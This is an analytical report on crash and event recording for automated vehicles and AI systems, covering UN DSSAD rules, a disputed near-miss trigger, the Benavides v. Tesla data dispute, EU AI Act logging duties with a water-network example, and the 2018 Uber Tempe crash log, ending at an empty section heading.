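UN Regulation 157 introduced the DSSAD in 2020, for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and let the driver look away until the system asks for help. Its recorder stores a short list of events:

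- activation and deactivation of the system;
- a request that the driver take over;
- reduction or suppression of the driver's input by the system;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the EDR;
- a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the system slows or stops the car because the driver has not responded;
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

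Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a cause. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running, which removes one obstacle to replay.

The list mainly helps establish whether the person or the system was driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, a page in a database of vehicle regulations, describes the recorder as originally intended to record interactions between driver and system, with particular attention to liability. According to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, a record that the system was in control would, in Britain for example, make the company behind the system legally liable, not the person on board.

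The list provides little information for any other purpose. For example, it might show an emergency manoeuvre at 14:09:31 and a collision at 14:09:32. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in that second, but the record contains nothing about what was on the road.

### What the 2026 rules add

The new DSSAD still keeps a list of time-stamped events, which now includes exits from the ODD and fallback responses (what the system does when it can no longer drive normally). It also records detailed time-series data, starting when a trigger such as a collision occurs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this data covers vehicle dynamics and sensor information.

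In April 2026, the draft annex still had a blank cell where it should have stated whether vehicles must record images. The working group on recorders agreed to make image recording mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 97 metres in seven seconds.

| | EDR | DSSAD, Regulation 157 | DSSAD, Regulation 185 and GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
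| Main question | How did the crash unfold? | Who was driving? | How did the system drive? |
| Trigger | Sudden change of speed, airbag or similar device | Each listed event | Each listed event; for detailed data, triggers such as a collision |
| Content | Speed, pedals, belts, acceleration | Event, cause, date, time | Events, vehicle dynamics, sensor information, detected objects |
| Images | None | None | From 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after |

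Much of this began as a guidance document on the DSSAD, which the World Forum endorsed in June 2025 and had published for reference (GlobalAutoRegs, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*, 2025). The working group then moved the content into Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of GTR 26 and put general requirements into the main text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. At the same meeting in January 2026, the Swedish representative asked whether anyone planned to align Regulation 157 with the new provisions. Until that happens, a car with an older type of lane-keeping system can comply with the short list alone.

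A separate guidance and interpretation document explains the rules with examples but is not binding. The group left the meaning of "readily accessible" data to this kind of guidance. A manufacturer and an investigator could therefore agree that the data must be readily accessible but disagree about whether a proprietary reading tool meets that requirement.

In February 2026 the group agreed on wording for power and communication failures. The rules need to cover these because a severe crash may cut the power before the last seven seconds are over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group did not agree on fire-resistant storage. It also postponed deciding whether automated vehicles need an EDR as well as a DSSAD. The tasks that the Netherlands has proposed for a new EDR group now include protecting data from fire and making triggers more sensitive.

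Neither Regulation 185 nor GTR 26 applies automatically in every country. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals that Regulation 185 will count as adopted, and enter into force at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. GTR 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Members that vote for a global regulation must start the process of turning it into national law, but they may still decide not to adopt it.

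The data recorder matters more in these rules than it would in a conventional vehicle regulation, because approval depends less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more of the evidence has to come from vehicles on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on such tests.

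### The Commission's proposal for a near-miss trigger

A recorder that keeps detailed data only after collisions will hold very few recordings, all made too late to help the people involved. Near misses are far more common, and the *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, sets out how to detect and record them so that engineers can improve later versions of the driving system. The British government raised near misses in the recorder group in January 2025, and the European Commission spent most of that year trying to define a trigger for recording them.

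The Commission chose time to collision, which also triggers the camera check in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. FAME's *Time to collision (TTC)* (2024), from a European project on automated mobility, defines it as the time left before a collision if those involved keep their current speeds, taking their paths into account. If that time fell below a threshold, the DSSAD would save its detailed data even without a collision.

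GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the titles and dates of the papers in this argument. At the end of September 2025, the Commission and the German engineering company fka presented an analysis of "Euclidean" time to collision. OICA, the international federation of carmakers, and CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, replied on 31 October with a joint position paper on the proposed trigger. The Commission submitted a definition on 5 November, and the two associations submitted their own amendments the next day. SAE International sent advice on thresholds in late November. On 2 December the Commission submitted two more papers, one of which combined the Euclidean version with a "predicted" one.

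Industry had objected to fixed limits of this kind before. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents technology companies, objected to a fixed time to collision in a draft EU act's requirements for lane changes and intersections, writing that such values can be excessive in some scenarios and insufficient in others. OICA and CLEPA probably had similar concerns about a recording trigger, and their members would also have to pay for the memory. In the parallel work on EDRs, industry opposed sampling ten times a second instead of twice because it would be burdensome to implement, while regulators wanted the higher rate for reconstructing accidents.

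The 2026 rules do not include the trigger. By February the Commission was writing proposals for a second phase, and in March the group noted that it still had to clarify what a near miss is and what recording one would contribute to safety.

### A threshold of 1.5 seconds

A few calculations show that DIGITALEUROPE's complaint was fair. The threshold of 1.5 seconds in this example is an assumption.

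Suppose an automated car brakes at a constant rate *a* and stops a distance *m* behind a stationary vehicle. When it has a distance *s* left to travel, its speed is √(2*as*) and the gap is *s* + *m*, so the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed, is (*s* + *m*) / √(2*as*). This is smallest when *s* equals *m*, and the minimum, √(2*m*/*a*), does not depend on the speed at which the car started braking.

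In ordinary traffic, a car might brake gently at 2 m/s² and stop 2 metres behind a queue. Its lowest time to collision is then 1.41 seconds, so the recorder saves this routine stop. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a broken-down vehicle late, brakes at 8 m/s² (close to the limit on a dry road) and stops 10 metres short, its lowest time to collision is 1.58 seconds, so the recorder does not save the event.

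| Situation | Lowest time to collision | Saved at 1.5 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle stop from 50 km/h, 2 metres behind a queue | 1.41 s | Yes |
| Emergency stop from 130 km/h, 10 metres short of a stationary car | 1.58 s | No |
| Car at 90 km/h first brakes 14 metres behind a lorry doing 54 km/h | 1.4 s or less | Yes |
| Car follows another at 108 km/h with a gap of 6 metres | None, as the speeds are equal | No |
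| Car narrowly passes a pedestrian it never detected | None, as the system has no object to measure | No |

Raising the threshold to 2 seconds would capture the emergency stop and many more routine ones. Excluding low speeds would remove most of the routine stops, but also near-collisions with pedestrians in car parks. Engineers could instead set the limit on the required deceleration, which is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. This stays below 2 m/s² in the gentle stop and reaches about 7 m/s² in the emergency stop, so a limit of 4 m/s² would separate them. That limit would narrowly fail to capture the lorry case, where the required deceleration is 3.6 m/s².

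The car following at 6 metres is a problem for both measures. It is 0.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and no planner should leave so small a gap. If the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does nothing, the ordinary time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds after 0.44 seconds, and the cars collide 0.8 seconds later. *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment* describes an enhanced version that includes relative acceleration and therefore reacts sooner. It would give 1.2 seconds as soon as the braking began. However, its formula wrongly assumes that a braking car keeps decelerating after it has stopped, and so starts to drive backwards.

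The Commission's Euclidean version presumably uses the straight-line distance between two road users, which works at any angle. Distance alone would be a poor trigger because some road users are always close, and *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (2022) gives the example of two cars side by side on a motorway. Dividing the distance by the rate at which it shrinks solves that problem, but in towns the car would save a recording for nearly every person it drove past. For example, a pedestrian might be standing on the pavement, 2 metres to the side of the car's path. When the car is 20 metres from passing them at 50 km/h, the straight-line distance is 20.1 metres and shrinks by 13.8 metres a second, which gives 1.45 seconds.

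Predicting the paths of the car and the pedestrian would avoid this, which may be why the Commission added a predicted version. But in many automated vehicles, another learned component makes the prediction. If that component wrongly predicts that a child will stay on the kerb, the error both makes the car drive on and keeps the trigger from firing.

False triggers use memory. A car with eight two-megapixel cameras, at 30 images a second and three bytes per pixel, produces about 20 gigabytes of uncompressed images in 14 seconds. If fifty routine stops a day each triggered a recording, they would produce about a terabyte, though compression would cut this to a small fraction. False triggers also reduce privacy, since most of the people recorded would have been in no danger.

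All this supports leaving a fixed threshold out of the first version. It is weaker support for omitting a near-miss trigger altogether, because a car could also start recording when it brakes hard or when two of its sensors disagree. Intermediate drafts of amendments to both regulations are planned by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, so any such trigger is probably at least two years away.

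### Perception and planning in the record

The most useful entries for the learned part of the system are the images and the list of detected objects, which show what was in front of the car and what the perception component reported. In the hypothetical case of the pedestrian in the dark coat, the camera network failed for 3.6 seconds, so a seven-second window would cover the entire failure if the car detects the collision and triggers the recording. The images would show a person crossing while the object list stayed empty until the last few frames, and an investigator could attribute the failure to perception within an hour.

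How much more the investigator can learn depends on the definition of a detected object. The group approved a definition in February 2026, after the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had submitted a joint proposal on the subject. The software typically discards boxes whose confidence score is below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, a list of accepted objects omits both a pedestrian with a score of 0.45 and one with 0.02, so the investigator cannot tell the two cases apart. In the first case the network nearly detected the pedestrian and a lower limit might have saved her life, while in the second the network needs different training.

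Planning is harder to reconstruct. If the pedestrian is on the object list three seconds before impact and the car does not brake, perception worked at least in part. The system may have wrongly predicted that she would stop, or it may have predicted her path correctly and chosen a bad manoeuvre. The vehicle dynamics are the same in both cases. To tell which error occurred, an investigator needs the predicted path and preferably the alternatives that the planner rejected. A manufacturer that stores only speed, steering and objects will not have this data. The log from the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe contained considerably more detail of this kind.

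The field for detected objects also assumes that the system produces a list of objects. An end-to-end system may never do so, because a single network turns camera images into steering and braking. The Commission submitted a proposal for such systems in March 2025. A manufacturer could add an output that lists objects for the recorder, but the driving part of the network would not necessarily use that list. The record might then correctly list a pedestrian whom the car hit, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that perception had worked.

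Even mandatory images may not be enough to rerun the model. An image that lets a person recognise the scene may come from only one of eight cameras, at reduced resolution. Many driving networks also retain information from earlier frames, so the seven seconds may not include everything that influenced the decision. The DSSAD stores data for later use, so it does not help staff who are monitoring the car remotely while it is still moving. This need became important after the Cruise crash in San Francisco in 2023.

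### Access to the data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A record is useful only to people who can get it. In 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot engaged drove through a T-junction in Florida and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at high speed. The impact killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The DSSAD rules did not exist then, and they would not have applied anyway because Autopilot is a driver assistance system, which does not replace the driver. In September 2025 the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, submitted a paper on recorders for such systems to a UN working group.

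Within about three minutes of the crash, the car's computer packed sensor video, data from its internal network and the EDR record into one file and sent it to Tesla's server, Electrek (2025) reported from the trial. When the server confirmed receipt, the computer "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking normally removes a file's directory entry but leaves the contents in memory until other data overwrite them. This was routine for Autopilot computers at the time, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*.

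During the lawsuit, Tesla told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist. Their expert Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer who reconstructs accidents, examined the contents of the Autopilot computer and testified that Tesla had had the file within minutes of the crash. According to a Washington Post passage quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers also turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had experience with damaged Teslas. He plugged a copy of the computer's memory into his laptop and found the missing data within minutes.

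Tesla said that it had made a mistake and had not believed the data was there. The automatic deletion in the car fits that account, since the software did the same after other crashes and nobody had to decide to hide anything. But the deletion does not explain why Tesla failed to find the copy on its own server over several years of litigation. The plaintiffs regarded this as deception. Whether it was deception or a mistake mattered less for their purposes, because either way they could not check Tesla's answer without taking the car's computer apart.

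The recovered data did not by themselves settle the question of fault, because they could not show whether a reasonable system would have sounded an alarm. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that, according to the plaintiffs, data and video showed Autopilot detecting the Tahoe and then failing to warn the driver. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been looking for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. Pedal position is an ordinary EDR field, and a detection is the kind of entry a DSSAD should contain.

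In a webinar covered in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated vehicle safety, said that Teslas also have a small memory card inside the main computer, with data that can go back to the day of purchase. He said the format is proprietary and extraction is "super painful". In the same webinar, the lawyer Mike Nelson advised owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car until they know what happened, since an insurer that writes it off may otherwise dispose of it. Both options are for people who can afford experts. They would be largely unnecessary if police could read a DSSAD with standard equipment, from memory that the car does not erase after an upload.

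In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay 243 million dollars, including punitive damages. The plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for 60 million. Tesla maintained that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. Fortune reported that on 29 August the company asked the judge to order a new trial, throw out the award or reduce it substantially.

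## The EU AI Act's logging duty and the standards meant to fill it in

The UN rules for automated vehicles list the data that a recorder must store. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Council of the European Union, 2024) covers many kinds of systems, including lifts, credit scoring and water supply. For nearly all of them, it states only the purposes a log must serve, and the company that makes the system decides what to record. Two technical standards are meant to add detail, but both were still drafts in the summer of 2026.

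### Three purposes and one fixed list

Article 12(1) requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must build in this capability.

The second paragraph asks for a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The log must capture events relevant to:

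- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may lead to a substantial modification;
- monitoring by the provider after sale;
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

A system presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use. A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

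The third paragraph contains the only list of required log contents, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrotechnical association VDE, the log must at least show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. Such a list is possible because all these systems do much the same thing. The Act specifies no log fields for other systems, such as pump controllers or ventilators.

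### Retention, access and the right to an explanation

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. If an outside service runs part of the system, perhaps nobody has to keep the whole record. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

Article 21 lets a national authority demand access to a provider's logs if it gives reasons. None of these articles gives an injured person access, so plaintiffs like those in *Benavides v. Tesla* would still depend on the courts to get the data.

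Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the plan. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Article 72 covers the system as a whole and, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems, but does not mention interaction between components inside one system.

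Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the deployer owes this explanation, although the provider usually knows far more about the system's internals, and that the right does not cover how the system produced its output. The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure, so a household that loses its water supply has no right to an explanation under Article 86. A patient injured by a learned medical device generally has no such right either, because the Act regulates medical devices through a different annex.

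### Which products the Act reaches, and when

Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Section A of Annex I lists product laws, for example those on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. AI covered by these laws is high-risk if the product law requires an independent conformity assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Commission may limit how Article 12 applies to these products where the product law gives equivalent protection.

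Aircraft, road vehicles and trains are in Section B of Annex I, so Article 12 does not bind them directly. The Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, into account when it writes rules for those sectors, as EASA's draft specifications for aviation illustrate. These requirements do not include the retention periods or Article 72.

The July 2026 amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but with a much closer link to the Act. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect Article 12, the Act's other technical requirements, and the provider's duties on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. This list omits the deployer's duty to keep logs. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist under that regulation yet,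 although its existing safety requirements apply in full.

| Systems | Legal route | Logging duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Water, gas, heating and electricity supply; road traffic management | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices | AI Act, Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Additions to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
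| Aircraft, road vehicles, trains | Their own sector laws | No date in the AI Act |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The EU postponed them mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A pressure controller launched in 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2035 without a log that complies with Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

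Mahale sees a gap of about sixteen months in this calendar. Article 86 and the duty to investigate serious incidents have applied since August 2026, but the duty to keep the logs that an explanation or investigation would need does not start until December 2027. A literal reading of the transitional rule makes this gap less important. For systems already on the market when the logging duty starts, the Act binds providers and deployers only if the design later changes significantly. These systems include every one sold during the sixteen months.

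### What the two standards add

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. A standard becomes harmonised in this sense only when the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems generally. According to the draft, CEN/CLC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a log entry can contain a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. An annex gives an example data structure for these entries, called an information model, which companies may adapt. The draft groups the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring (such as detection of drift or out-of-distribution inputs) and human oversight.

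The draft bases the choice of events on risk management. The company uses the hazards the system could create to decide which events the system should detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. For a pump, the company might decide to record every sudden pressure drop but only hourly averages of the motor temperature. It must justify its criteria and the accuracy of the timestamps in the technical documentation. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

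The European standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), connects this general method to Article 12. It groups events by the purposes in the Act and requires companies to keep reassessing which events they log. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, such as a valve that stays closed after a command to open. The required level of traceability depends on the hazard. If the harm would be irreversible, the company must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months. For instance, repeated pressure swings can weaken an old water main for years before it bursts.

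The European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for general logging requirements, and an annex maps the draft's clauses to the Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) traces this division of labour to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which the international and European standards bodies avoid duplicating each other's work.

In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international standard 2026, so that edition may come out well before the European one. The catalogue entries for the European versions give forecast publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970. Neither is a harmonised standard yet, and in September 2026 Mahale found no reference in the Official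 Journal to any such standard under the Act. If the forecasts hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months between publication and the start of the logging duty.

### A log for a water network

Suppose a water utility buys a system that controls the pressure in one district. A learned forecaster predicts demand, and a learned controller sets the district's supply valve using the forecast, the measured flow and a hilltop pressure reading. The system is high-risk because the Act's definition of a safety component, as amended in 2026, includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Too much pressure can burst a main, and too little can let contaminated groundwater in through leaks. The definition excludes AI used solely for non-safety optimisation, but this system would not qualify even if the supplier described it as a way to save energy and reduce leaks.

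The hilltop is 20 metres above the valve, which lowers the pressure there by about 2 bar. Friction in the pipes lowers it by another 0.1 bar at the usual night flow of 12 litres a second, and this loss rises with roughly the square of the flow. With the valve at 3.5 bar, the hilltop normally gets 1.4 bar, and the utility's minimum is 1 bar.

One night the hilltop sensor freezes at 1.4 bar. At 03:12 a fire crew opens a hydrant and the flow rises to 32 litres a second. Friction now takes 0.7 bar, so the real pressure on the hill falls to 0.8 bar. Using the fields from the ISO/IEC draft, the provider's log might contain these entries:

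| Time | Source | Event | Data | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Update manager | Version change | Forecaster 2.7 replaces 2.6; controller remains 4.1 | Notice |
| 03:10:00 | Controller | Pressure decision | Flow 12 l/s, hilltop 1.4 bar, forecast 12 l/s; valve at 3.5 bar | Routine |
| 03:15:00 | Controller | Pressure decision | Flow 32 l/s, hilltop 1.4 bar, forecast 13 l/s; valve at 3.5 bar | Routine |
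| 03:15:01 | Input monitor | Out-of-distribution input | Flow 32 l/s; highest night flow in training 24 l/s | Warning |
| 03:20:02 | Sensor check | Expected change absent | Flow up by 20 l/s, hilltop reading unchanged | Alarm |
| 03:27:40 | Operator 14 | Manual override | Valve set to 4.2 bar | Notice |

These entries work quite well for identifying risks. They show that the flow was outside the training data and that the hilltop reading was probably wrong. An engineer can calculate the real pressure from the flow and conclude that it was below the minimum for 13 to 18 minutes. But this depends heavily on the sensor check. If the provider had not thought of a frozen sensor, its log would show a steady 1.4 bar on the hill all night. The version change would alert someone to a possible substantial modification, but they would need the technical documentation to find out whether the provider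 had planned for it.

For monitoring after sale, the routine entries matter more than the warnings. With the warnings alone, the provider could count unusual nights but not tell how often the forecaster is wrong or whether its errors are growing. Six months of data would also be too little. Water demand follows the seasons, so the provider needs data from at least two Julys to find out whether July forecasts are getting worse.

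It is harder to judge whether the log serves the deployer's purpose. It contains a warning at 03:15:01, but the operator did not intervene until more than twelve minutes later. Perhaps the warning appeared on a screen nobody was watching, or went only into a file. The log would probably comply with Article 12 either way, because the article requires the system to record events that help the deployer monitor it but does not require it to stream them live. Under the ISO/IEC draft, how quickly the log must be accessible depends on the use.

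### The missing record of how components interacted

The log would probably satisfy all three purposes, but the utility still could not tell which component to repair. The controller had the correct flow value but did nothing, and it may have relied on the frozen sensor, the low forecast, or both. The forecaster is an obvious candidate because the provider had updated it 75 minutes earlier.

The entry for 03:15:00 includes a forecast of 13 litres a second but not the time the forecaster made it. If it made the forecast at 03:11, before the hydrant opened, the forecast was reasonable, but the system did not update it often enough. If it made the forecast at 03:14, it failed to react to a flow that had already more than doubled. These faults need different repairs, and the log does not show which one occurred.

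Mahale argues that nothing in the Act would produce the missing information. Annex IV requires a description of how software components "build on or feed into each other", but that description covers only the general design. Article 12 requires a record of events, but it ties the level of detail to purposes that concern the whole system. The provider must therefore document how the forecaster feeds the controller, but may well log both components without recording which forecast the controller used at 03:15.

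The paper is about AI agents, which string together model calls, searches and other software tools, and its main example is a credit decision. The argument also applies to the water system, because the Act prescribes no minimum log contents for either. Mahale proposes that each step carry an identifier and record the identifier of the step whose output it used. In the water system, the entry for 03:15:00 would then refer to a particular forecast, flow reading and pressure reading.

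These links would let an engineer reconstruct the sequence. To establish the cause, the engineer would also have to rerun the controller with a corrected pressure reading or a corrected forecast. Mahale's proposal covers much of the data needed for this as well, but nobody has tried it on a system in service.

A complete record would not always settle the matter either. Mahale simulated a four-step chain in which one step retrieved information and a later one acted on it. One rule selects the step where the outcome became inevitable, and another selects the step whose own action made the difference. The results differed in 52 of 60 runs. Both rules are defensible, so an investigator would have to state which one they used.

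### Should the law leave this to standards?

A law that covers all sectors can reasonably leave the choice of log fields to standards. No single list would suit a water valve, a lift and a loan application, and a list fixed in 2024 would have been hard to change. If developers learn what is worth logging only after a system is running, that is a good reason to let engineers choose the fields and revise them.

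However, the Commission's request to the standards bodies does not ask for this detail. Its entire specification for record-keeping, which Mahale quotes, is two sentences long and tells the bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12. The request therefore does not settle what the logs must contain, which the law leaves to the standard.

The opening pages of prEN 18229-1 and the CEN/CLC draft of ISO/IEC 24970 are available in an online catalogue, although Mahale treated the contents of prEN 18229-1 as unknown because drafts at that stage are not public. These pages partly answer the objection. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft lists communication between a system and its components as a possible source of log data. It also requires logs to make connections between events traceable, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider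 could therefore leave the connections out if it decided that a simple alarm manages the risk well enough.

The European draft is weaker on this point. For Article 12, CEN defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. The water log already allows this, since it shows the software versions and a flow outside the trained range. The definition does not include finding out why the controller did nothing.

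The case for letting standards choose the fields is therefore strong, but it does not cover the links between entries. An identifier for the output that a component used works the same way in a pump as in a credit decision, so legislators could have required one without knowing anything about either. The requirement could still be added to the European standard before publication, which would be easier than adding it to the Act.

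### Storage, privacy and security

Storage would not be much of an obstacle here. If the system makes a decision every five minutes and each entry takes 500 bytes, including the identifiers, 100 districts produce 14.4 megabytes a day. Ten years of entries come to about 53 gigabytes, less than the camera in EASA's landing example produces in an hour. A utility could therefore keep its logs for as long as the provider must keep the technical documentation. The same policy would be extremely expensive for systems that process images.

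The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging can also slow a system, and it requires the provider to specify how the system handles logging failures, such as full log memory. A water controller should not stop just because it can no longer write to its log. It could overwrite the oldest routine entries and keep the alarm entries, or fall back to a fixed pressure until someone frees space.

The privacy risk of logging depends on the forecaster's inputs. The total flow into a district reveals almost nothing about individuals, but household meter readings taken every 15 minutes show when people get up and when they are on holiday. The log could store only the sum of the readings, but then nobody could rerun the forecaster on its original inputs. One compromise would be to delete the household readings after a few weeks unless an alarm occurred. This would preserve the evidence for most incidents but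 not for slow drift.

Security risk is probably the log's most serious drawback for a water utility. An attacker could learn from it which flow triggers a warning, that the controller may rely on a single hilltop sensor, and that the night operator took twelve minutes to respond. Any copies held by the provider or an authority must also be protected. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft lets third parties access logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. A cautious utility may keep the full log on its own servers and send the provider only monthly summaries of forecast errors and alarms. The provider could still detect a decline from these summaries, but would have to ask the utility for individual entries to investigate it.

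## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: what a detailed log could explain

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified to drive itself. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators a log that included the software's predictions of where Herzberg would go.

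### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to track each object and label it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). The first label for Herzberg came from the radar and all the later ones came from the lidar. The speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
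|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Plans to slow for a right turn (3.6 s) |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
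| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

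The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had begun to slow about 1.5 seconds before it hit Herzberg, and the log of its plans shows that it was slowing for the right turn at the next junction. From the speeds alone, an investigator might conclude that it was reacting to her.

The predicted paths were wrong because they depended on how the software labelled an object. The software calculated each path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

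At 4.2 seconds the label changed to "vehicle", which left the software without a history, and it predicted a stationary object. At 3.9 seconds the label was still the same, so the software had a short history and a goal, and it predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane. Herzberg was walking across the road, almost at right angles to that path. The same sequence occurred at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds with the label "bicycle".

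Even the correct label would have helped only in part, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still use their measured speed to predict a crossing if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

### The delay before braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software braked up to its limits only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

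The log makes it possible to estimate how much the delay mattered. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking at once but kept to its braking limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph, because the braking force would have built up slowly. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking would therefore have avoided the collision or made it much less severe, but removing only the delay or only the limits would have achieved little.

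Volvo's simulations support this estimate. The car's factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The wrong predictions contributed more to the crash than the delay did. With 2.5 seconds left, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its braking limits, ignoring any brake lag. With 1.2 seconds left, it could no longer stop in time within those limits.

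The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her report unusual events, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. Video showed her looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

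### What the log did not explain

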